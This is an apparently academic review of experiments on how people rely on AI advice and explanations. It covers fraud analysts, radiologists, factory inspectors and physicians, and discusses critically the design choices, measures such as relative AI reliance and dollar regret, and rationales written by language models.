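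### A model that people can predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had each participant both predict a model's output and make a decision with its help. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It used either two features or all eight, and the screen either showed or hid the weights. Everyone saw all eight features of the same 12 test apartments. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to these four versions or to a group without a model.

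As the researchers expected, people found the two-feature model with visible weights the easiest to predict. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because on average the model was more accurate than they were. They also said they were more confident in its predictions, so the questionnaire predicted their behaviour no better than the proxy task did.

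The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights, which showed the cause of the error, corrected it less than people who could not see them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

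Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the reason. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they learned there was a model. Participants with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. The researchers infer that the weights had overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

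These results are evidence against using forward simulation in place of testing decisions. The display that made the model easiest to predict did not improve decisions on ordinary cases, and showing the model's weights made it harder for participants to correct a large error. However, the evidence on errors comes mainly from one invented apartment. Participants also had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, which may have made them think about the model more than a buyer or an estate agent would.

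### Whether people read the explanation

In a real decision, people may ignore the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues discovered this by accident while studying trust (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025). Their participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and tuition debts. The analysis covers 283 people, who each made 15 predictions under a sequential protocol. The AI was right on 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw which features had mattered most, shown as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

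In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw it, 87% did not follow it, although all had passed a standard attention check. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before making their final decision.

These participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, so they were not simply clicking through the task. The hidden instruction was also a poor test of attention because it appeared with the easiest case. Every participant's first answer to that case was right and the AI agreed, so nobody had much reason to read further. Across all cases, participants spent only about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Experiments on explanations should therefore report results for disagreements separately,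 because a small average effect may mean only that people rarely needed the explanation.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. This gives a relative AI reliance of 0.48 and a relative self-reliance of 0.66. Like analyst B, they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have persuaded them to follow the AI without helping them tell whether it was right.

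That last comparison is only suggestive. Spillner and colleagues collected the data on text and bar charts in a later round, with a different AI, so any differences from the other groups may not be due to the format. They also chose the analysis after seeing the failed attention test.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people skip explanations because reading them isn't worth the trouble, rather than because of a general bias towards trusting machines. In their account, people weigh the effort of solving the problem, or of checking the AI's answer, against the benefit of being right.

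Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer without checking earns 8 cents on average. Checking the answer, and correcting it if it's wrong, earns almost 10. Checking therefore makes sense only if the participant values the time and effort it takes at less than 2 cents. An explanation encourages checking if it reduces that time and effort enough. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the gain from checking falls to 0.2 cents, and far fewer explanations will be worth reading.

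Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 participants, using mazes like the one Fok and Weld describe. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The researchers used the common measure of over-reliance.

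The first study, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. On 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 grids, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On 50-by-50 grids, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. The theory predicts this result for the largest mazes, where tracing a route saves the most work. But the researchers had also expected an improvement on the middle size and did not find one.

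Other studies varied how hard the explanation was to use. Some participants read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to match to the maze step by step. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when a correct answer paid more. The last study used the choices of 76 people to measure how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to use.

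This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the researchers varied it deliberately, whereas Fok and Weld classified explanations after the results were known. It could also explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. If an explanation takes as long to check as the problem takes to solve, people gain little by reading it. But anyone who traced the route through these mazes could see every error. The fraud analyst can't check her list of features this way, so making it quicker to read would not necessarily help her.

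### Different support for different tasks

If an explanation's value depends on the work it saves, the best kind of support may vary by task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question with science and engineering students, who earned money for every correct answer. Two of the studies used visual puzzles in which students worked out the pattern in a grid of shapes and chose the missing panel from eight options.

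In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

The second study assigned 100 students to five groups. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between AI-only support, a heatmap, a written rationale and a list of probabilities for the eight options. The groups did not all see the same puzzles, because the researchers chose ten for each group so that the AI would be right on exactly six.

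The third study used ten LSAT logic questions, again with an AI that was right on six. The 80 students were in four groups of 20.

| Shown with the AI's answer | All answers correct | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Rationale by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Rationale by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
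| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the language model's rationales helped students follow good advice and reject bad advice. The students did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but none of them worked without the AI, so the study can't establish complementary performance. The finding also conflicts with the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which written arguments for the AI's answers to LSAT questions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, although the new study took its expert rationales from that experiment.

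Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas people have to translate it into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. Their studies can't confirm this because the logic questions and the puzzles also differed in the AI model, the quality of the rationales and the accuracy of the probabilities. Any of these differences could explain the results. To isolate the effect of the task type, researchers would have to keep these other factors as similar as possible.

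### When the AI's errors favour one answer

Two AI systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. One common cause is class imbalance, where a model's training data contains far more cases of one outcome than of others. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of symptoms. They used two models. One was trained on equal numbers of each disease, and the other was trained mainly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. Each participant saw 60 cases with each model. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right on exactly half, and they showed the advice without explanations.

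Average relative AI reliance was 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the unbalanced one. Relative self-reliance was 0.58 and 0.75, respectively. Participants rejected more bad advice from the unbalanced model, but they also rejected most of its good advice when their own first answer was wrong. A benchmark that fixed the AI's overall accuracy but not its pattern of errors could therefore give very different results for the same explanation.

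The researchers also wanted to know whether a biased model worsens base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. In a standard example from medical screening, about 10 of 1,000 women over 40 have breast cancer. A test that detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women will flag 8 women with cancer and 99 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 7% chance of having cancer, but even doctors often give a much higher figure.

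Before diagnosing anyone, participants read that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. With the unbalanced model, they chose dengue more often after seeing the advice. Over time, they also chose it more often in their first answers, before seeing any advice. With the balanced model, their choices of dengue declined. The researchers added this analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so the result needs replication. If it holds, it is a problem for the sequential protocol, because participants' first decisions gradually come to reflect what they have learned from the AI.

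The experiment's scoring of these decisions was flawed because participants had read that dengue was very rare, but the synthetic cases came from a collection with equal numbers of all three diseases. Someone who rejected a dengue diagnosis because of its rarity would have been reasoning well, but could still have lowered her relative AI reliance. Some of the drop to 0.12 may therefore reflect sensible use of the stated base rates. Following Hullman and colleagues' requirement that participants know the true prior would have prevented this mismatch.

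### Measuring the complexity of a task

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which results should carry over to a new decision. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, propose comparing tasks by their complexity. They use a definition by Robert Wood, a researcher whose work on the subject dates from the 1980s. It has three dimensions:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information that a person has to process. The AI's advice counts as one, and an explanation adds one or more.
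- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps needed to complete the task.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change while the person is working, for instance because she can choose whether to ask for advice.

Wood expressed total complexity as a weighted sum of the three dimensions, but nobody has established the weights. Salimzadeh and colleagues therefore score each dimension separately. They scored two of the laboratory tasks above and one clinical task as follows.

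| Task | Component | Coordinative | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the fat content of food | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| Estimating apartment prices | 11 | 24 | 12 |
| Assessing stroke patients' rehabilitation | 25 | 60 | 0 |

The first column shows that someone assessing a stroke patient has to combine about eight times as much information as someone judging a plate of food. An explanation that works well beside a photograph may therefore add to an already crowded screen in a stroke assessment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that such crowding can hide errors.

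The other columns are less informative. Coordinative complexity largely measures session length, because each case counts as a step. A factory quality-control experiment with 210 questions scored 420, while one medical diagnosis task scored 1. The stroke assessment gets zero for dynamic complexity, although a patient's condition can change between appointments. The method also leaves out the stakes and any information that the participant needs but doesn't have, two limits that Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

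They applied the method to 127 papers on human-AI decisions, published between January 2019 and August 2022, and name only three that had considered complexity when designing the task. Excluding extreme cases, the average task involved 6.9 pieces of information and 25.1 steps. Dynamic complexity was between 0 and 2 in 95% of tasks, so the problem almost never changed while participants worked on it. Only about 14% of the studies used proxy tasks, but most of the remaining tasks were also much simpler than professional work. In addition, 67.7% of the studies did not state how serious a mistake would be.

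### What makes a task realistic

Most laboratory tasks differ from professional decisions in six ways besides complexity, and the evidence that these differences matter is stronger for some than for others.

The effect of stakes has the clearest experimental support. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study on payment, the 114 participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when correct answers paid more. An experiment that pays a flat fee may therefore exaggerate over-reliance. But a small bonus is a poor substitute for a doctor's responsibility to a patient, and higher stakes don't guarantee careful thought. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that doctors often rely on mental shortcuts even in diagnosis.

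The AI's error rate can change which explanation works better. In the food experiment, people decided more accurately with similar plates when the AI was wrong, and slightly, though not significantly, more accurately with ingredient lists when it was right. If their accuracy in each situation stayed the same, an AI that is right 75% of the time, as in the experiment, would lead to correct decisions in 74% of cases with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the figures would be 77% with similar plates and 79% with ingredient lists. People might also check the AI less often if they rarely found a mistake. The AI systems in this section were wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, largely because experimenters need enough errors to study. In the class-imbalance experiment, the kind of error mattered even when the error rate was fixed.

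Professionals often have information that the model lacks. In the apartment experiments, all participants could see that one bedroom and three bathrooms was a strange combination, which the model did not account for. They used this knowledge better when they had estimated the price first or when a note drew attention to the combination. So an explanation can affect whether people apply what they know. But none of the experiments tested this directly by giving some participants outside information and withholding it from others.

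Participants set their own pace in all of these experiments, so none of them tests the effect of a deadline. Time pressure would probably make people check less, especially when an explanation is slow to read. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who saw text explanations spent about four times as long on their final decision as those with AI-only support, and a fraud analyst with a queue of orders might not have that time.

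In linked decisions, one choice affects the next. If an analyst escalates too many doubtful orders in the morning, her senior colleague may have no time for a more suspicious one in the afternoon. The laboratory cases were separate, so a mistake on one plate of food had no effect on the next. The growing number of dengue diagnoses suggests that people still carry habits from case to case, but it doesn't show how explanations work when decisions depend on one another.

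Feedback in laboratory tasks is usually either immediate or absent, whereas a lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during the main part of their experiments because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm fail. For a similar reason, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last in their first experiment. Both teams assumed that feedback changes reliance, but neither compared immediate with delayed feedback, so their experiments do not show whether delay changes which explanation is best.

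### What simple tasks do well

Adding all of these features at once would make an experiment realistic but hard to interpret. Researchers who use a maze task know the right answer, can make the problem harder without changing anything else, and can ensure that every wrong route crosses a wall. The apartment experiments gave everyone the same ten ordinary apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between randomly assigned groups could be explained only by the display. A merchant could not keep its fraud cases constant while changing one feature at a time.

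Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could also afford a large sample because they paid each of the 1,250 people in their first experiment only $2.50, about $3,100 in total. They chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 in how far people's estimates were from the model's predictions. A finding of no difference is much more informative with a sample that large than with 20 people per group.

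Cheap experiments are also easier to repeat. After an unexpected average result, the same researchers could check it with different prices, ask people for their estimates first, and then test whether a simple warning solved the problem. Those steps produced a plausible explanation of why people missed the error. Researchers who have only three fraud analysts to study can then look for that specific effect and include the warning as a possible remedy. The same display may not overload an analyst, though, since she knows her screen and sees similar orders every day.

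## Experiments with professionals on their own kind of decision

Professionals might use explanations better than crowd workers do, because they can compare them with years of similar cases. The most instructive test is a pair of experiments in which the same three fraud analysts reviewed orders for the same merchant, with the same explanation methods. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that the analysts were less accurate with the model's score than without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more realistic design and found that the analysts were more accurate with the score. Neither team found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone.

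### The first fraud experiment

Jesus and colleagues took orders from the review band, where the merchant's model is least certain, and sampled them so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline. They first saw only the details of each order, then the details and the score, and finally the score with the coloured list of features. The list came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees).

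| What analysts saw | Orders | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Genuine orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Order and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

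With the score alone, the analysts' accuracy dropped from 62% to 51%, barely better than a coin toss. The drop was significant at the researchers' chosen 10% level (p = 0.08). Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but Jesus and colleagues report that these differences were not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, which contradicts the original paper.

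### A more realistic version

Only about 15% of the orders in the review band are really fraudulent, and accuracy gives a mistake on a $20 order the same weight as one on a $2,000 order. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore kept the real fraud rate and let the analysts escalate orders, as they do at work. They also added the two placebo explanations and measured the money lost to wrong decisions:

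Percent dollar regret = expected loss from wrong decisions / possible revenue from all genuine orders

The researchers based the costs on the merchant's data and the analysts' advice. They assume that a genuine customer who places a $100 order will later spend another $300. If an analyst declines her order, the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing her later spending, for an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes surcharges and the further fraud that lax checks attract. Escalated orders count as correct decisions, but each adds ten minutes to the time.

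| What analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Order and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
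| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score significantly improved accuracy and saved 28 seconds per order, about 22 of them because analysts escalated fewer orders. None of the explanations improved on the score alone, and placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. The differences in regret were not significant, even when the researchers varied their assumptions about costs.

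The results also show why accuracy is a poor measure for this task. An analyst who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were with any version of the screen, but would catch no fraud. Her regret would be about 13% if fraudulent orders were worth as much as genuine ones, so the real analysts' reviews saved money. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, because they declined few genuine orders but missed a lot of fraud.

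### Which design choices changed the conclusion

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of each. The table below gives a rough estimate of how much the share of fraud matters by itself. It applies the rates at which analysts caught fraud and declined genuine orders in the first experiment to a set of orders with 15% fraud. The regret figures use the second experiment's costs and assume all orders are equally valuable.

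| First experiment | Published accuracy | Accuracy with 15% fraud | Regret with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Order and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

At a lower fraud rate, and with the same behaviour from the analysts, the order-only condition falls from first place to fourth on accuracy and is practically level with LIME and SHAP on regret. The first experiment's finding that analysts decide best without the model therefore depends on an artificial mix of orders and on counting all errors equally. The calculation assumes that the analysts would have behaved the same way with less fraud, which may not be true. They declined only about a quarter of the orders when half were fraudulent, probably because they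 expected the usual rate.

The score alone still comes last, so the mix of orders doesn't explain why the score seemed to hurt in one experiment and help in the other. Chance may partly explain it. The published rates imply that 46% of the orders in the first group were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score group. Since the analysts approved most orders in both groups, the extra fraud alone would have lowered their accuracy with the score.

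The second experiment has a similar weakness on its most important outcome, missed fraud. Each version had 500 orders, of which only about 75 were fraudulent. The analysts caught about 49% of these with the score and 38% to 41% with real explanations. That is a difference of six to eight orders, too few to tell whether explanations made them miss fraud. Among the explanations, the analysts also saw SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have been faster with the placebos because they had learned to ignore the list.

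Like their accuracy, the analysts' opinions varied between the two experiments. In the first, they rated LIME worst at helping them work faster, perhaps because its lists were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of them. In the second, they were sure of their decision on 36% of orders with LIME, more than with any other version, compared with 24% with the score alone. The two questionnaires asked different things, though, and confidence tended to rise as the second experiment went on. The higher confidence did not lead analysts to escalate fewer orders.

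### Heatmaps for circuit boards and chest X-rays

The strongest evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses, randomly assigning participants to receive either AI advice alone or the same advice with a heatmap.

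In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. They all saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items people caught and the share of sound items they passed.

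| | AI-only support | With heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
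| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points among factory workers and 4.7 points among radiologists, without slowing either group. The factory workers found more defects, whereas the radiologists found no more lesions and improved only by raising fewer false alarms. They correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. They also overruled the AI's wrong advice less often, so the heatmaps seem to have made them more likely to follow the AI, which was usually right.

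Both experiments provide little evidence about wrong advice. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on just five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Recruiting more people would not have solved this problem, because everyone judged the same few errors.

The tasks may explain much of the benefit. A factory worker has about ten seconds to search a board full of small components, and a heatmap shows her where to look. She can then compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. This is the kind of easy check that helped people in the maze experiments. A heatmap also shortens a radiologist's search, but she still has to judge whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion, which may be why radiologists benefited less.

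Senoner and colleagues emphasise a different reason, that experts can compare the explanation with their knowledge of the field. But in their own follow-up, crowd workers with no experience of circuit boards gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps, nearly as much as the factory workers did, so most of the benefit probably came from the easier search.

Persuasion could also account for part of the effect. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and factory workers without heatmaps overruled it often enough to score seven points below it. Stating its accuracy might have closed some of that gap. Neither experiment tested such a statement or a placebo heatmap. Placebos are feasible in clinical work. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created them by shuffling the features and their contributions, had experts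 check that the results were implausible, and showed them to clinicians without warning. In the experiments by Senoner and colleagues, the groups with heatmaps slightly outscored the AI, but no group worked without it, so the researchers can't establish complementary performance.

### Smaller effects in other clinical experiments

Heatmaps improved accuracy much less than the AI's prediction did in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. This was one of the better studies available. The reviewers judged only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, to have a low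 risk of bias.

The quality of the advice may also affect how much an explanation helps. In a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians descriptions of patients along with advice from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. Senoner and colleagues cite a gain of 1.5 percentage points from explanations over AI-only support, and suggest that it was small because the biased models had reduced participants' trust. That is possible, but the neurosurgeons gained a similarly small 0.8 points from a heatmap, and their model was not deliberately biased.

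In another experiment, accuracy fell when explanations became more detailed. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 17 radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 other clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They used an AI system with an accuracy of 81%. Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

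- no AI;
- the AI's diagnosis;
- the diagnosis and the probability of each class;
- the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image;
- the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately.

The clinicians did better with every version of the AI than without it. They were correct about 74% of the time with the diagnosis alone or with probabilities, but only about 66% and 67% of the time in the last two stages. Both drops were statistically significant, but they were smaller than one image in ten for each clinician, so tiredness or slightly harder images could have caused them. The AI may also have made more mistakes in those stages. A better design would have varied the order of the stages and rotated the images among them.

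Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, appear to analyse the same sessions. They conclude that clinicians relied too much on the AI when it reported high confidence, which reduced their accuracy. The published figures don't support this. Compared with advice that had no confidence score, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when confidence was high (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower when it was low (p = 0.675). The p-values were probably swapped, because other results in the same table suggest that the two estimates are about equally precise, in which case the larger drop should have the smaller p-value.

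If so, accuracy fell when the AI's confidence was low, as one would expect if its confidence was lower for difficult images. The clinicians also trusted the AI less in those cases, agreed with it less and took longer to decide, which looks like a sensible response to uncertain advice.

### Physicians and a worthless classification

All of these experiments were short, and people might learn to recognise bad advice once they see its consequences. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The AI gave a label without reasons, so both experiments are about advice, not explanations.

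In the first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The AI labeled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's actual effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

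The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. On average, each physician left about 13 "low" patients untreated. Since the drug worked equally well for everyone, treating those patients would have led to 6 or 7 more recoveries. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Their average rating was 51 for "low" patients but 69.5 for "high" patients.

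The labels probably distorted these ratings by changing what the physicians saw. On average, the physicians left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug. They had much better evidence about "low" patients, and rated the drug's effect on them almost perfectly. People may therefore fail to learn from feedback that advice is bad if they follow it so often that they never see what happens when they don't. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not notice.

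It may be too harsh to call all of this a failure to learn. The physicians did not know how reliable the AI was, and one who assumed that its developers had tested it on thousands of patients could reasonably give the label more weight than 60 cases of her own. As Hullman and colleagues argue, experimenters need to provide this information before judging how well people learn. The experiments also don't show whether an explanation would have helped. If it had shown that the labels depended on something irrelevant, some physicians might have tested the drug more evenly, but a plausible, false explanation could have made their testing less even.

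### From the experiment to the job

An experiment with professionals can show whether a screen changes the decisions of people who know the work, and it can measure outcomes that a simplified task lacks, such as escalations. The size of the workforce often limits the sample. The merchant in the fraud experiments had only three analysts for this task, so the averages described only three people, even though the large numbers of orders made them more precise. The Siemens factory had no more than 56 workers on a shift.

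Those three analysts used the explanations differently. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, one said that the lists could point her to data worth checking, if they usually fitted her experience. Another ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read each list carefully and checked it against the order. If all of a company's analysts worked like the third, explanations might add far more time than the average suggests.

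Clinical researchers can recruit from many hospitals, but they usually have to replace patients with vignettes or stored images. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) limited their experiment to eight cases so that enough physicians would finish it. They acknowledge that a website can't reproduce the risk of a real decision or the discussions physicians have about a patient. Their sample also included many physicians with less experience, which could exaggerate reliance on wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

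Simulation lets researchers safely include dangerous AI recommendations, which they could not do with real patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined a mannequin and reviewed each patient's data, and then an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour.

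Each experiment also tests a method with only one screen design and one model. The fraud analysts suggested bringing the most important details together in one window so that they wouldn't have to scroll through the whole order. SHAP values could determine which details appear there, as they did for the six items in the coloured list, and this might save analysts time instead of slowing them down. The fraud experiments therefore show only that this way of presenting SHAP did not help, not that SHAP is useless to fraud analysts.

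The same screen may affect analysts differently at work than in an experiment. The analysts said they normally receive regular feedback, including examples of their mistakes, and one found the experiment much less stressful than real reviews because there were fewer orders. Their managers also change priorities during the year, for instance around Black Friday, when orders need faster decisions. An explanation that takes an extra 15 seconds might be acceptable in a quiet month but too slow in late November.

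## Experiments with explanations written by language models

The fraud analysts in the last section saw lists of features. A language model could instead write them a sentence, such as "This is a $900 order to a new address, after two failed payments." Heatmaps and feature lists come from a calculation on the model, whereas a written rationale is additional text that a language model generates. Several measures designed for heatmaps therefore don't apply to written rationales.

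An explanation written by a language model may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM, compares this with people who say they recognised a cat by its pointy ears, which doesn't explain how they recognised it. A deletion test needs a ranking of features, which a written paragraph doesn't provide. A tester can still check single claims. If an explanation cites failed payments, for instance, the tester can set them to zero and see whether the recommendation changes.

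A rationale can also argue for its answer. Heatmaps made by shading words at random persuaded people too, but randomizing a written rationale would make a poor placebo, because shuffled sentences would no longer look like an explanation. A better placebo would be a fluent rationale from a language model given the recommendation but not the case.

A language model's explanation may contain new evidence, in which case Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 does not apply. For example, the language model might search the web and find that the shipping address belongs to a parcel-forwarding company. The rational benchmark then has to include the explanation, and any improvement may come from the new fact rather than from insight into the model being explained.

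Finally, if users can ask questions, two people with the same case may read different explanations. Researchers can still calculate accuracy and relative AI reliance, which depend only on the advice and people's decisions, but they are then testing a whole conversation rather than a single explanation.

### Screening submissions to an innovation challenge

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, compared AI recommendations with and without a rationale, using real submissions to a health challenge run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw a written rationale for it. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 submissions should go forward. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72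 were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners.

Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding a rationale to the recommendation made evaluators more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions.

A 2026 version of the paper, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that bare recommendations improved decisions but narrative explanations did not. Both versions found that the rationale added nothing to the recommendation, but only the earlier one found that people who read the rationale did better than people working alone.

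The consultancy Okoone gives figures from the newer version. Evaluators agreed with the AI's recommendation in roughly 75% of cases whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked without AI. That gap suggests the earlier "19%" meant percentage points. Okoone also writes that evaluators accepted 67% of recommendations overall, which is close to the average of the three groups and so probably includes people who never saw the recommendations.

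If total agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed. Okoone and Wright both report that the rationale made people follow more recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. People turned down more submissions that the expert panel would have advanced, and let through fewer that it would have rejected. A single accuracy score can hide this change in errors. How much harm it does depends on the decision. A good idea rejected at the first stage may never get another chance, while a weak one that advances can still be rejected later. In a fraud review, leaning towards rejection might save money.

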